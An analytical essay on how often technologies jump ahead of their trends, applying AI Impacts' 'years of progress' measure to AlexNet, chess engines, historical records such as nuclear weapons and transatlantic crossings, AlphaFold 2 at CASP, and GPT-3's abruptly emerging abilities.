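A straight line isn't a natural fit for error rates, because it eventually goes below zero and treats a fall from 50% to 49% as no easier than a fall from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also uses the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, and describes both as more plausible. The reciprocal is the number of photographs a program labels per mistake, which rose from 3.9 to 6.1 with AlexNet.

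| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Gain in years at the earlier rate | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

All three figures are below ten years, but none is reliable, because the competition was only two years old and the earlier rate comes from a single change, between 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner had scored 27% instead of 25.8%, the jumps would have been 8, 10 and 14 years. Changes to the test could easily have caused a difference of 1.2 points, since the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two years. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable across years because the dataset stayed equally large. That is reasonable for the fourfold fall in error over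 the whole period, but less so for the 2.4-point fall in the first year.

AlexNet was far ahead of its rivals in 2012, but in hindsight it looks like the start of a much faster trend. The next-best team that year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet cut the winning error by 36%, compared with a cut of only 9% in 2011. The winning error then fell by 29% in 2013, to 11.7%, and by 43% in 2014, to 6.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015, a further cut of 47%.

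Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other and publishes their Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a given gap between two players' ratings always implies the same expected result. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump of ten years or more. One rating, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend.

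On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet was also four years ahead, but the chess result is the clearer departure because it followed 24 years of regular progress. Faster hardware contributed to the chess gain, since the association moved some programs to faster computers at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The new program probably accounts for part of the gain too, because two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped at around that time.

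### How often large jumps happened

Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century in at least one trend:

| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
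| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, and they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

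The yearly rate is low partly because some of the trends progressed slowly for centuries. AI developers now make more measurable progress in a year than pyramid builders made in several lifetimes, so the share of progress is probably the better guide for AI. If AI resembled the technologies in the sample, someone estimating the chance that a particular level of capability will arrive in a sudden leap could start from 14%.

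But AI Impacts chose its sample by looking for jumps. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them, and searched for images of abrupt graphs. Technologies that improved smoothly were much less likely to come up. The share of all technology trends with a large, robust jump is therefore probably well below 32%, and the same bias inflates the other rates.

The 32% figure is only a rough upper bound. AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. It also counted related metrics separately, so the Pyramid of Djoser appears in three trends for the height of structures. Four of the ten events involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the sample is less varied than 38 trends might suggest.

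The type of metric also mattered. Sixteen trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of them had a jump of over a century, counting both robust and non-robust jumps. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump that large. The ship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. A determined builder can make a large jump on a metric that others have had little reason to improve. AI companies compete hard on benchmarks, which leaves less room for this kind of jump, though six trends are too few to be conclusive.

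The only AI cases in the sample were image recognition and chess, and neither had a jump of even ten years. The investigation also ended before the 2020 version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came out.

### Jumps that begin a faster trend

AlexNet's pattern of a jump followed by faster progress was common. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year before it jumped by nearly 60 kelvin in 1987. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

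A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know the reverse, how often jumps come with a change of rate. Twenty trends had a jump of some kind, and in 14 of them (70%) at least one jump came with a change of rate. That is still a strong association, although Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

The method produces some of this association. AI Impacts adopts a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row, so it measures the first record after a speed-up against the old, slow rate. If a metric with yearly records starts improving 14 times as fast, the first new record represents 14 years of progress at the old rate. One of those years was expected, so the record counts as a 13-year jump, even though only the rate changed. For superconductors, where the speed-up was about 14-fold, this effect explains only a small part of the 140 years.

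After a jump, a forecaster who adds it to the old trend and assumes progress will continue at the old rate will often forecast too low again. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are a recent example, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* associates them with faster progress on several measures.

### Fast trends that overtake slow ones

Some large jumps were predictable because a narrow trend was rising quickly beneath a broader one. Until 1957, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by aircraft. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the record at 288 knots in 1945, and its figures imply that this record had been rising by about 18 knots a year. The first intercontinental missile flew at roughly 10,000 knots, so

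D = (10,000 − 288) / 18 − 12 ≈ 530 years

which AI Impacts rounds to about 500.

Rockets had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect this record until they could cross the ocean. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile fired at 45 degrees needs a horizontal speed of

u = √(gR / 2)

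to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, that is nearly 7,000 knots. A missile at 2,314 knots would have been only 100 years ahead of the aircraft trend, but it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The first missile to cross the ocean therefore had to break the record by centuries, unless aircraft had become far faster in the meantime.

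A forecaster who followed only the transatlantic record could not have seen this coming, but anyone who followed rocket speeds could have, as Grace points out. The miss counts as a departure from the broad trend, but as forecaster error if one thinks a reasonable forecaster should have been watching rockets.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight was a similar case. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped in one day, although aeroplanes had improved gradually over sixteen years.

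### How the assumed curve changes the answer

The *Great Eastern* had about six times the tonnage of the largest British warships of its day. *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses warships as a stand-in for all ships because AI Impacts lacked long-run data on the largest ships of all types. Warship tonnage had grown by roughly 0.4% a year on average. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about 420 years. AI Impacts puts the jump at 416 years of earlier progress by tonnage and 407 by weight.

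But the growth of warships had been speeding up, and a hyperbola fits it well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

With the fitted values of c and d, the denominator shrinks to zero in about 1869, and the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The curve therefore predicts a ship of any size by 1869, which means a ship launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years early. The jump is 11 years by tonnage and 13 by weight. These figures are about as large as the curve allows, so their small size doesn't show that the ship was only slightly ahead of its time.

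Ships followed neither the curve that reached infinite size in 1869 nor the one that implied rivals would need four centuries to catch up. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* finds that the first longer ship appeared in 1899, 41 years after the launch, and uses that gap as the size of the jump. This measures how long other builders took to catch up, which requires data from after the launch, while AI Impacts measures how far off a forecast based on the old trend would have been. A jump of 400 years at the old rate therefore doesn't mean that the technology arrived 400 years early.

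Nuclear weapons are a firmer case because the jump is enormous under either an exponential or a linear trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. That jump equals several thousand years of earlier progress if the trend is exponential, and about three million years if it is linear.

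Grace's results suggest that badly fitting curves created some of the smaller jumps. In ten trends, earlier progress looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. Only about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape had one.

The choice of scale matters as much for AI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that if ability rose in proportion to METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined. The horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in roughly ten weeks. On a logarithmic scale, this is a jump of about six months at the long-run doubling time of 210 days, or three months at the 2025 doubling time of 135 days. On a linear scale starting in 2019, it is a jump of about nine years. If METR's uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 was much too high, there may have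 been no jump.

AI Impacts' thresholds are also too high for a trend this fast. At one doubling every 210 days, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 170,000, turning a 40-hour horizon into more than 3,000 years of full-time work. A one-year jump would more than triple the horizon. That could matter a great deal, but AI Impacts would not count it. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that progress will be smooth enough to manage.

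Analysts now measure AI jumps in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that the same model was on trend on Epoch AI's general index, which combines 37 benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of that index, Mythos made about six months of progress in two months, which is a four-month jump by AI Impacts' formula.

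The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. The writer Ramez Naam found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend for all companies, because Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3*. Greenblatt disputes that this analysis is meaningful. If Naam is right, Mythos would have surprised someone forecasting Anthropic's next model but not someone forecasting the best model from any company.

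## AlphaFold and the protein structure contests

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins so accurately that the organisers of the field's main contest declared the basic problem solved. AI Impacts' method for measuring jumps in progress suits this case well, because the contest had run every two years since 1994.

### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but experiments to find the shape, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, are slow and sometimes fail. So researchers have tried for decades to compute the shape from the sequence.

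The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not made public. They release only the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes. Because the answers are still secret, nobody can tune a method to them, which makes the results more trustworthy than most benchmark scores. In 2020, 97 research groups submitted over 67,000 predictions, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

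The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and count the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 30% of the chain is within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of it within 8, the score is 70. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the 2018 contest, gives rules of thumb for interpreting scores. A random model scores between 20 and 30, a model above about 50 has the right overall shape, and one above about 75 also has many of the atomic details right. Above 90, a prediction is about as good as an experiment, because experiments also have errors.

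Some protein structures are much easier to predict than others. If experimenters have already determined the structure of a related protein, a team can use it as a template. The hardest category, which the organisers call free modelling, contains proteins with no recognisable relative among the known structures.

### Scores on the hardest proteins

On free-modelling targets, CASP reports that the best submitted models averaged 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered. The nearest comparable figure for 2020 is about 85, which is where Kryshtafovych and colleagues' trend line for the best models ends for the most difficult targets. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 84.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 38 hard targets. That average isn't quite comparable with the earlier ones, because 15 of the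 38 targets were borderline cases, which should raise it, and it counts only AlphaFold 2's first-choice models, which should lower it.

AlphaFold 2's better-known median score of 92.4 covers all the targets, including the easy ones, so comparing it with the 65.7 from 2018 would overstate the gain by about seven points.

For earlier contests, the best guide is Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds structure-prediction methods himself and competed in 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he describes the best scores on these hard targets as basically flat for about ten years before 2012. They barely rose in 2014, then rose in 2016 by about as much as they would in 2018. He puts AlphaFold's 2018 gain at about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. Applying these ratios to CASP's averages gives a rough series:

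| Contest | Average score on the hardest targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 39 | |
| 2014 | about 40 | about 1 |
| 2016 | 52.9 | about 13 |
| 2018 | 65.7 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | about 85 | about 19 |

The first two scores are reconstructions, and either could be several points off. AlQuraishi followed the top-ranked team in each contest, while CASP averaged the best model from any team.

### The size of the 2020 jump

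In years of earlier progress, the jump is

D = (85 − 65.7) / r − 2

where r is the earlier yearly rate. From 2016 to 2018 the score rose by 6.4 points a year. At that rate the 2020 gain represents three years of progress, and since two years had passed, the jump is one year. From 2012 to 2016 the score rose by about 3.6 points a year, which makes the jump a little over three years.

The two answers differ because the slower rate averages two years in which scores barely rose with two in which they rose quickly. Calculating the rate from an earlier starting year makes the jump larger still. If the score was also about 39 in 2002, the average rate from 2002 to 2016 was only one point a year, and the jump equals 17 years of progress at that rate.

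The size of the jumps also depends on the scale, as it did for AlexNet. The remaining error (100 minus the score) fell by 27% between 2016 and 2018 and by 56% between 2018 and 2020. The jumps are larger when measured by the logarithm of this error than by the score itself.

| Period used for the earlier rate | Jump measured by score | Jump measured by logarithm of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 1 year | 3 years |
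| 2012 to 2016 | 3 years | 11 years |
| 2002 to 2016 | 17 years | 42 years |

Only three of the six figures reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The top row most fairly reflects what a forecaster could have known in 2018. By then the score had risen about 13 points in each of two successive contests, so the fast rate did not depend on one lucky result. A forecaster who still used the average since 2002 would have ignored the faster pace of the most recent four years.

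AlQuraishi would probably find one to three years far too small. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he calls AlexNet's 2012 win in image recognition incremental by comparison. AlphaFold 2 did cut the error by more, 56% against AlexNet's 36%, but it took two years instead of one, which works out at about 34% a year. Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, its jump was also no larger than AlexNet's three or four, because protein prediction was already improving quickly. These comparisons leave out how useful the last points on the scale were to biologists. A predicted structure with the right overall shape is useful for some purposes, but one that is about as accurate as an experiment can replace some experiments.

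### What a specialist expected

After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, average scores might reach about 85 in four years, and he would then consider the problem of predicting overall shape solved. He saw no strong reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, partly because the rate at which experimenters published new structures was not increasing. He also suspected that some people had left the conference too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

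He thought it would take about ten years to get the fine details right, with most targets scoring above 90 only in the late 2020s. He didn't write this estimate down at the time and reported it only after the 2020 result, so the estimate is weaker evidence than his four-year one.

When AlQuraishi heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of around 80 over all targets. A few days later he learned that it was 92.4. He wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. The next-best team was roughly on course for 4, so his forecast was about right for everyone except DeepMind.

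His miss on the hardest targets can be split roughly into two parts. A score of 85 in 2022 implies about 75 in 2020, if progress is even. Extending the 2016 to 2018 rate gives 78.5. So

85 − 75 = (85 − 78.5) + (78.5 − 75)

and of the 10-point miss, 6.5 points were a departure from trend and 3.5 were forecaster error. He had reasons for his caution, and with the slower rate of 2012 to 2016 as the trend there would be no forecaster error of this kind at all. He was also only one forecaster, though the organisers, who had watched every contest, used the word "astonishingly" for the 2020 scores.

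### A redesigned system

The best argument for a real discontinuity is that DeepMind replaced its method between the 2018 and 2020 contests. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 system as "entirely different" from the 2018 one.

Both systems started from evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore gives clues about which parts of the chain are close together. The first AlphaFold fed statistical summaries of these comparisons into a neural network, which predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate step then searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

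AlphaFold 2's network worked directly on the compared sequences and produced the three-dimensional shape itself. It refined the shape by feeding its output back in as input several times. One advantage of training a single system all the way to the final shape, AlQuraishi explains, is that the system must learn to make the distances within the protein consistent. Distances that a network predicts separately can contradict each other, so that no real object could satisfy them all.

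The organisers had added a refinement category in 2008 because they believed that atomic accuracy would need physical simulation or something like it. AlphaFold 2's new design showed that this assumption was wrong, and no refinement method in 2020 came close to what it achieved directly. AlQuraishi, too, might have said beforehand that such accuracy was impossible without physics-based methods.

DeepMind's lead over its rivals is the most quoted evidence of a jump. For each target, assessors convert a team's score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average team. They then add up each team's z-scores. In CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment*, AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0, an average of 2.65 per target. The next group, from David Baker's laboratory, totalled 90.8, an average of 0.99. But z-scores compare teams within one contest, so a team could win by this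 much if its rivals did badly, without any unusual progress since the previous contest.

Kinch and colleagues make a more useful comparison, between AlphaFold 2 and the best first-choice model from any other team on each hard target. This method favors the other teams. Their models averaged 66.5, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6. The top models in 2018 had averaged 62. If the other teams had kept gaining 4.5 points per contest, they would have needed about eight years to match AlphaFold 2. That is probably an overestimate, because the 2018 figure includes DeepMind's own models, so the other teams had improved by more than 4.5 points. Still, the gap was wide. On ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 and the next-best first-choice model scored 42.9.

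The organisers' analysis found that the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few contests, so an easy set of proteins, which AlQuraishi had worried about, doesn't explain the result.

### A field that was already speeding up

Progress that supports the case for a continued trend began several years before DeepMind entered CASP, which also scores how well teams predict which amino acids are in contact. For many years, only about 20% of the best team's most confident contact predictions were right. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues' 2019 overview, that figure reached 47% in 2016, mainly because of better statistics for evolutionary data, and 70% in 2018, because of deep learning. Several teams did about equally well in 2018, so that gain was not DeepMind's alone.

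People close to the contest noticed the progress. Before the 2018 round, the organisers wrote in CASP's *13th Community Wide Experiment* that they hoped for "even more spectacular progress", especially from contact prediction. After it, Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets, wrote in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that the 2016 and 2018 contests were two huge transformations in a row.

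The first AlphaFold fits this trend fairly well. It put DeepMind ahead by roughly one contest's usual progress. The second-placed team in 2018 improved by almost exactly the average gain of the previous contests, and AlphaFold added about as much again. AlQuraishi thought two academic groups already had, between them, the pieces of a system that might have rivalled it. Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances and Yang Zhang's had a strong program for turning predictions into shapes, but they worked separately and in secret. By 2020 other teams had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and even their automatic servers performed about as well as the best entries of 2018.

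AlphaFold 2 is harder to explain in this way, because no other team was close in 2020. DeepMind then published the method, and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* finds that many of the stronger groups in 2022 built on it in some way. The best of them scored 90 or more on up to half of their predictions. That left so little room for improvement that scores for single proteins could no longer show whether the 2020 jump had started a faster trend.

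### Concentrated investment

AlQuraishi estimates that about ten people at DeepMind were working on structure prediction in 2018, compared with perhaps a few hundred researchers in dozens of academic groups. DeepMind's advantage came from working differently. Academic teams guarded their ideas until each contest was over, so researchers across the field learned from each other only once every two years. Academic teams also had few professional software engineers, and their students and junior researchers moved on after a few years.

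At DeepMind, experienced specialists shared results constantly and worked towards a single goal. They could test many ideas quickly, including complicated ones they later dropped. AlQuraishi guesses that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from simple new ideas and half from engineering. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind used about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks, which is a lot for a university but not surprising for the task. Drug companies could have afforded a similar effort, and he criticises them harshly for not making one.

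Progress in a small, divided field can jump even if AI as a whole is advancing smoothly. Useful methods from elsewhere can go unused in such a field for years, and a well-funded team that brings them in can make several years of improvements at once. Such jumps should be rarer in language models, where many rich companies already compete.

Investment alone doesn't explain the timing. If the gains had come only from a rich newcomer using up a backlog, the largest should have come in 2018, but the 2020 gain was larger. DeepMind's money and organisation made the redesign possible but didn't guarantee that it would work.

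### What forecasters could have predicted

A forecaster at the end of 2018 could have predicted two thirds of the rise in scores by 2020 (12.8 of 19.3 points) by extending the latest rate of improvement. Even the slower rate of 2012 to 2016 would have given about seven points, or a little over a third. The forecaster would also have had reason to put some probability on a larger gain, since a strong new team had just arrived and had used its method in only one contest.

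Forecasters could also have seen why this problem might attract such a team. AlQuraishi lists four features that suited DeepMind: a clear measure of success, plenty of data, a challenge that lay mainly in machine learning, and the promise of publicity. He made the list afterwards, but all four features were visible by 2018. A similar list could help forecasters find other fields where a sudden investment might produce a jump, though not predict when.

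The accuracy of the fine details was much harder to predict. Past scores did not indicate that a network could reach near-experimental accuracy without physical simulation, and experts had reasons to doubt it. AlQuraishi distinguishes engineering problems, where specialists know which pieces they need, from scientific ones, where nobody yet knows how to reach a solution. He argues that structure prediction was a scientific problem before AlphaFold 2, and that solving it might have taken a year, a decade or a century.

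## GPT-3 and abilities that appear suddenly with scale

AlphaFold 2 scored much higher than earlier systems because DeepMind had changed its method. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had nearly the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger. Its overall accuracy at predicting text followed a trend that OpenAI researchers had published four months earlier. No one could have predicted from that trend that the model would be able to add three-digit numbers.

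### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of about e⁻², or 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They found that loss falls as a power of C, the amount of computation used in training:

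L = (k / C)^0.05

Here k is a constant, and the formula assumes that developers increase model size and data in suitable proportions. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. This percentage is the same at any starting point, so the trend is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The trend held while computation grew by a factor of a hundred million.

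Cutting a loss of 2 by 11%, to 1.78, raises the typical probability of the correct token from 14% to 17%. It is hard to tell from these numbers what a better model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, which is smooth overall but doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

They also expected the trend to end, because no model can predict text perfectly. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second). Beyond that point, the predicted loss was lower than the training data should allow. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so it was reasonable to doubt that the trend would continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,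 treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data because the slope can differ between experimental settings.

### What was smooth and what was abrupt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on the same amount of text. They tested the models mainly by few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains some worked examples of a task, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. For instance, the prompt might contain several English words with their French translations, then an English word alone. Few-shot learning does not change the model's parameters. The usual practice until then was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of examples of each task.

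Average few-shot performance over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, though Brown and colleagues caution that this average is not a rigorous measure. Individual tasks behaved very differently from each other. These are the percentages of correct few-shot answers on four of them:

| Parameters | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
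| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100 | 80.4 | 0.4 |

The trivia score rose with each increase in model size. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1% for the six smallest models, then reached 80% by the eighth. No model could recover a word from its reversed spelling.

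The last jump in three-digit addition scores is partly due to which model sizes OpenAI trained. Each earlier step up in size multiplied the number of parameters by two or three, but the final step multiplied it by 13, and the score may have climbed steadily across that gap. Two-digit addition is better evidence of an abrupt change, because the score rose 44 points when the model only doubled in size.

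A forecaster's error would have depended heavily on the last model they saw. Across the first six models, accuracy on three-digit addition rose by about 0.13 percentage points per doubling in model size, which extrapolates to 1.5% for GPT-3. The next doubling, to 13 billion parameters, added nearly 8 points, and continuing at that pace gives about 38%. That is still far below GPT-3's actual 80%, but the 13-billion-parameter model would have been enough to show that accuracy was improving faster.

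Memorisation doesn't explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

### Three separate surprises

GPT-3's loss was the easiest thing about the model to predict. It followed the earlier power law through another hundredfold increase in computation, with little or no deviation. Expecting the trend to stop was an understandable forecaster error.

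Some researchers did expect larger models to disappoint. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a doubling in size between two record-holding models had improved the score by only 1.5 points, and critics argued that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 was about ten times as large as the record holder, or 3.4 doublings, so at the same rate it would have raised the record from 68% to 73%. It scored 76% without examples in its prompt and 86% with them. Extrapolating even the critics' rate would therefore have predicted most of the gain without examples, but not the extra ten points from few-shot learning.

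Few-shot learning itself was partly expected. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 had answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that few-shot learning would improve strongly with scale, as loss did, and GPT-3 scored 30% on the same test. Larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, examples raised the smallest model's score by about 10 points and GPT-3's by 15. OpenAI was right in advance about the direction of the change, which is much easier to predict than a score.

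The hardest thing to predict was which tasks would become possible. GPT-3 scored 65% on analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, compared with 57% for the average applicant. Yet it did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A forecaster who knew GPT-3's exact loss could not have predicted which test it would do well on.

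### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made this contrast their main argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss changes smoothly. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

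Average performance can rise smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly. If each of 100 skills goes from 0% to 100% at a different model size, and those sizes are spread evenly, the average rises one percentage point at a time. A forecaster can then predict how many skills the next model will gain but not which ones. Ganguli and colleagues saw this as a safety problem because the predictable average encourages developers to build larger models, which could gain harmful abilities without warning.

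The other two examples of sudden jumps are weaker than arithmetic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion, but that comparison skips a nearly 50-fold increase in size. Google's programming models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled, an abrupt but small gain.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which it defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Performance stays near chance until the model reaches some size, then rises well above chance. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It began to beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

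The Word in Context benchmark shows how easily experts can misread why a model fails. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 failed because of its design or training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. Scaling up was enough, although GPT-3's result had given experts good reason to think otherwise.

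The size at which an ability appears can also change. When Google trained models to follow instructions, models of 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at new tasks, and only much larger ones improved. Other researchers soon produced the same ability in smaller models with a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore do not claim that any ability requires a particular size. If training methods improve, a forecaster who treats today's threshold as fixed will expect the ability to appear later than it does.

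Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in 2023. They argue that, for a given task and family of models, emergent abilities appear because of how researchers choose to score the outputs. According to Quanta Magazine, when they scored answers to addition problems digit by digit instead of as a whole, larger models got gradually more of the digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better, but that there is no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

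### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is

P = p¹⁰

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.5, the model gets 0.1% of answers right. With p = 0.9 it gets 35%, and with p = 0.99 it gets 90%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55 percentage points to the final score, more than the 35 points gained by raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Someone who sees only the final score would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a sudden jump.

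The same idea can be tried on GPT-3's three-digit addition. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score:

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

The smallest model's accuracy per digit is about the same as random guessing. It nearly doubles by 6.7 billion parameters, though the original scores barely show this improvement. From there to GPT-3, the original score rises 89-fold, but accuracy per digit rises only 4.5-fold.

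All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains much of the jump, but perhaps not all of it. Accuracy per digit rose by 10 points over more than five doublings in model size, then by 23 points in the next doubling. This calculation is rough, since about half the sums have four digits and an error in carrying can spoil several digits at once, but it still does not show a steady rise.

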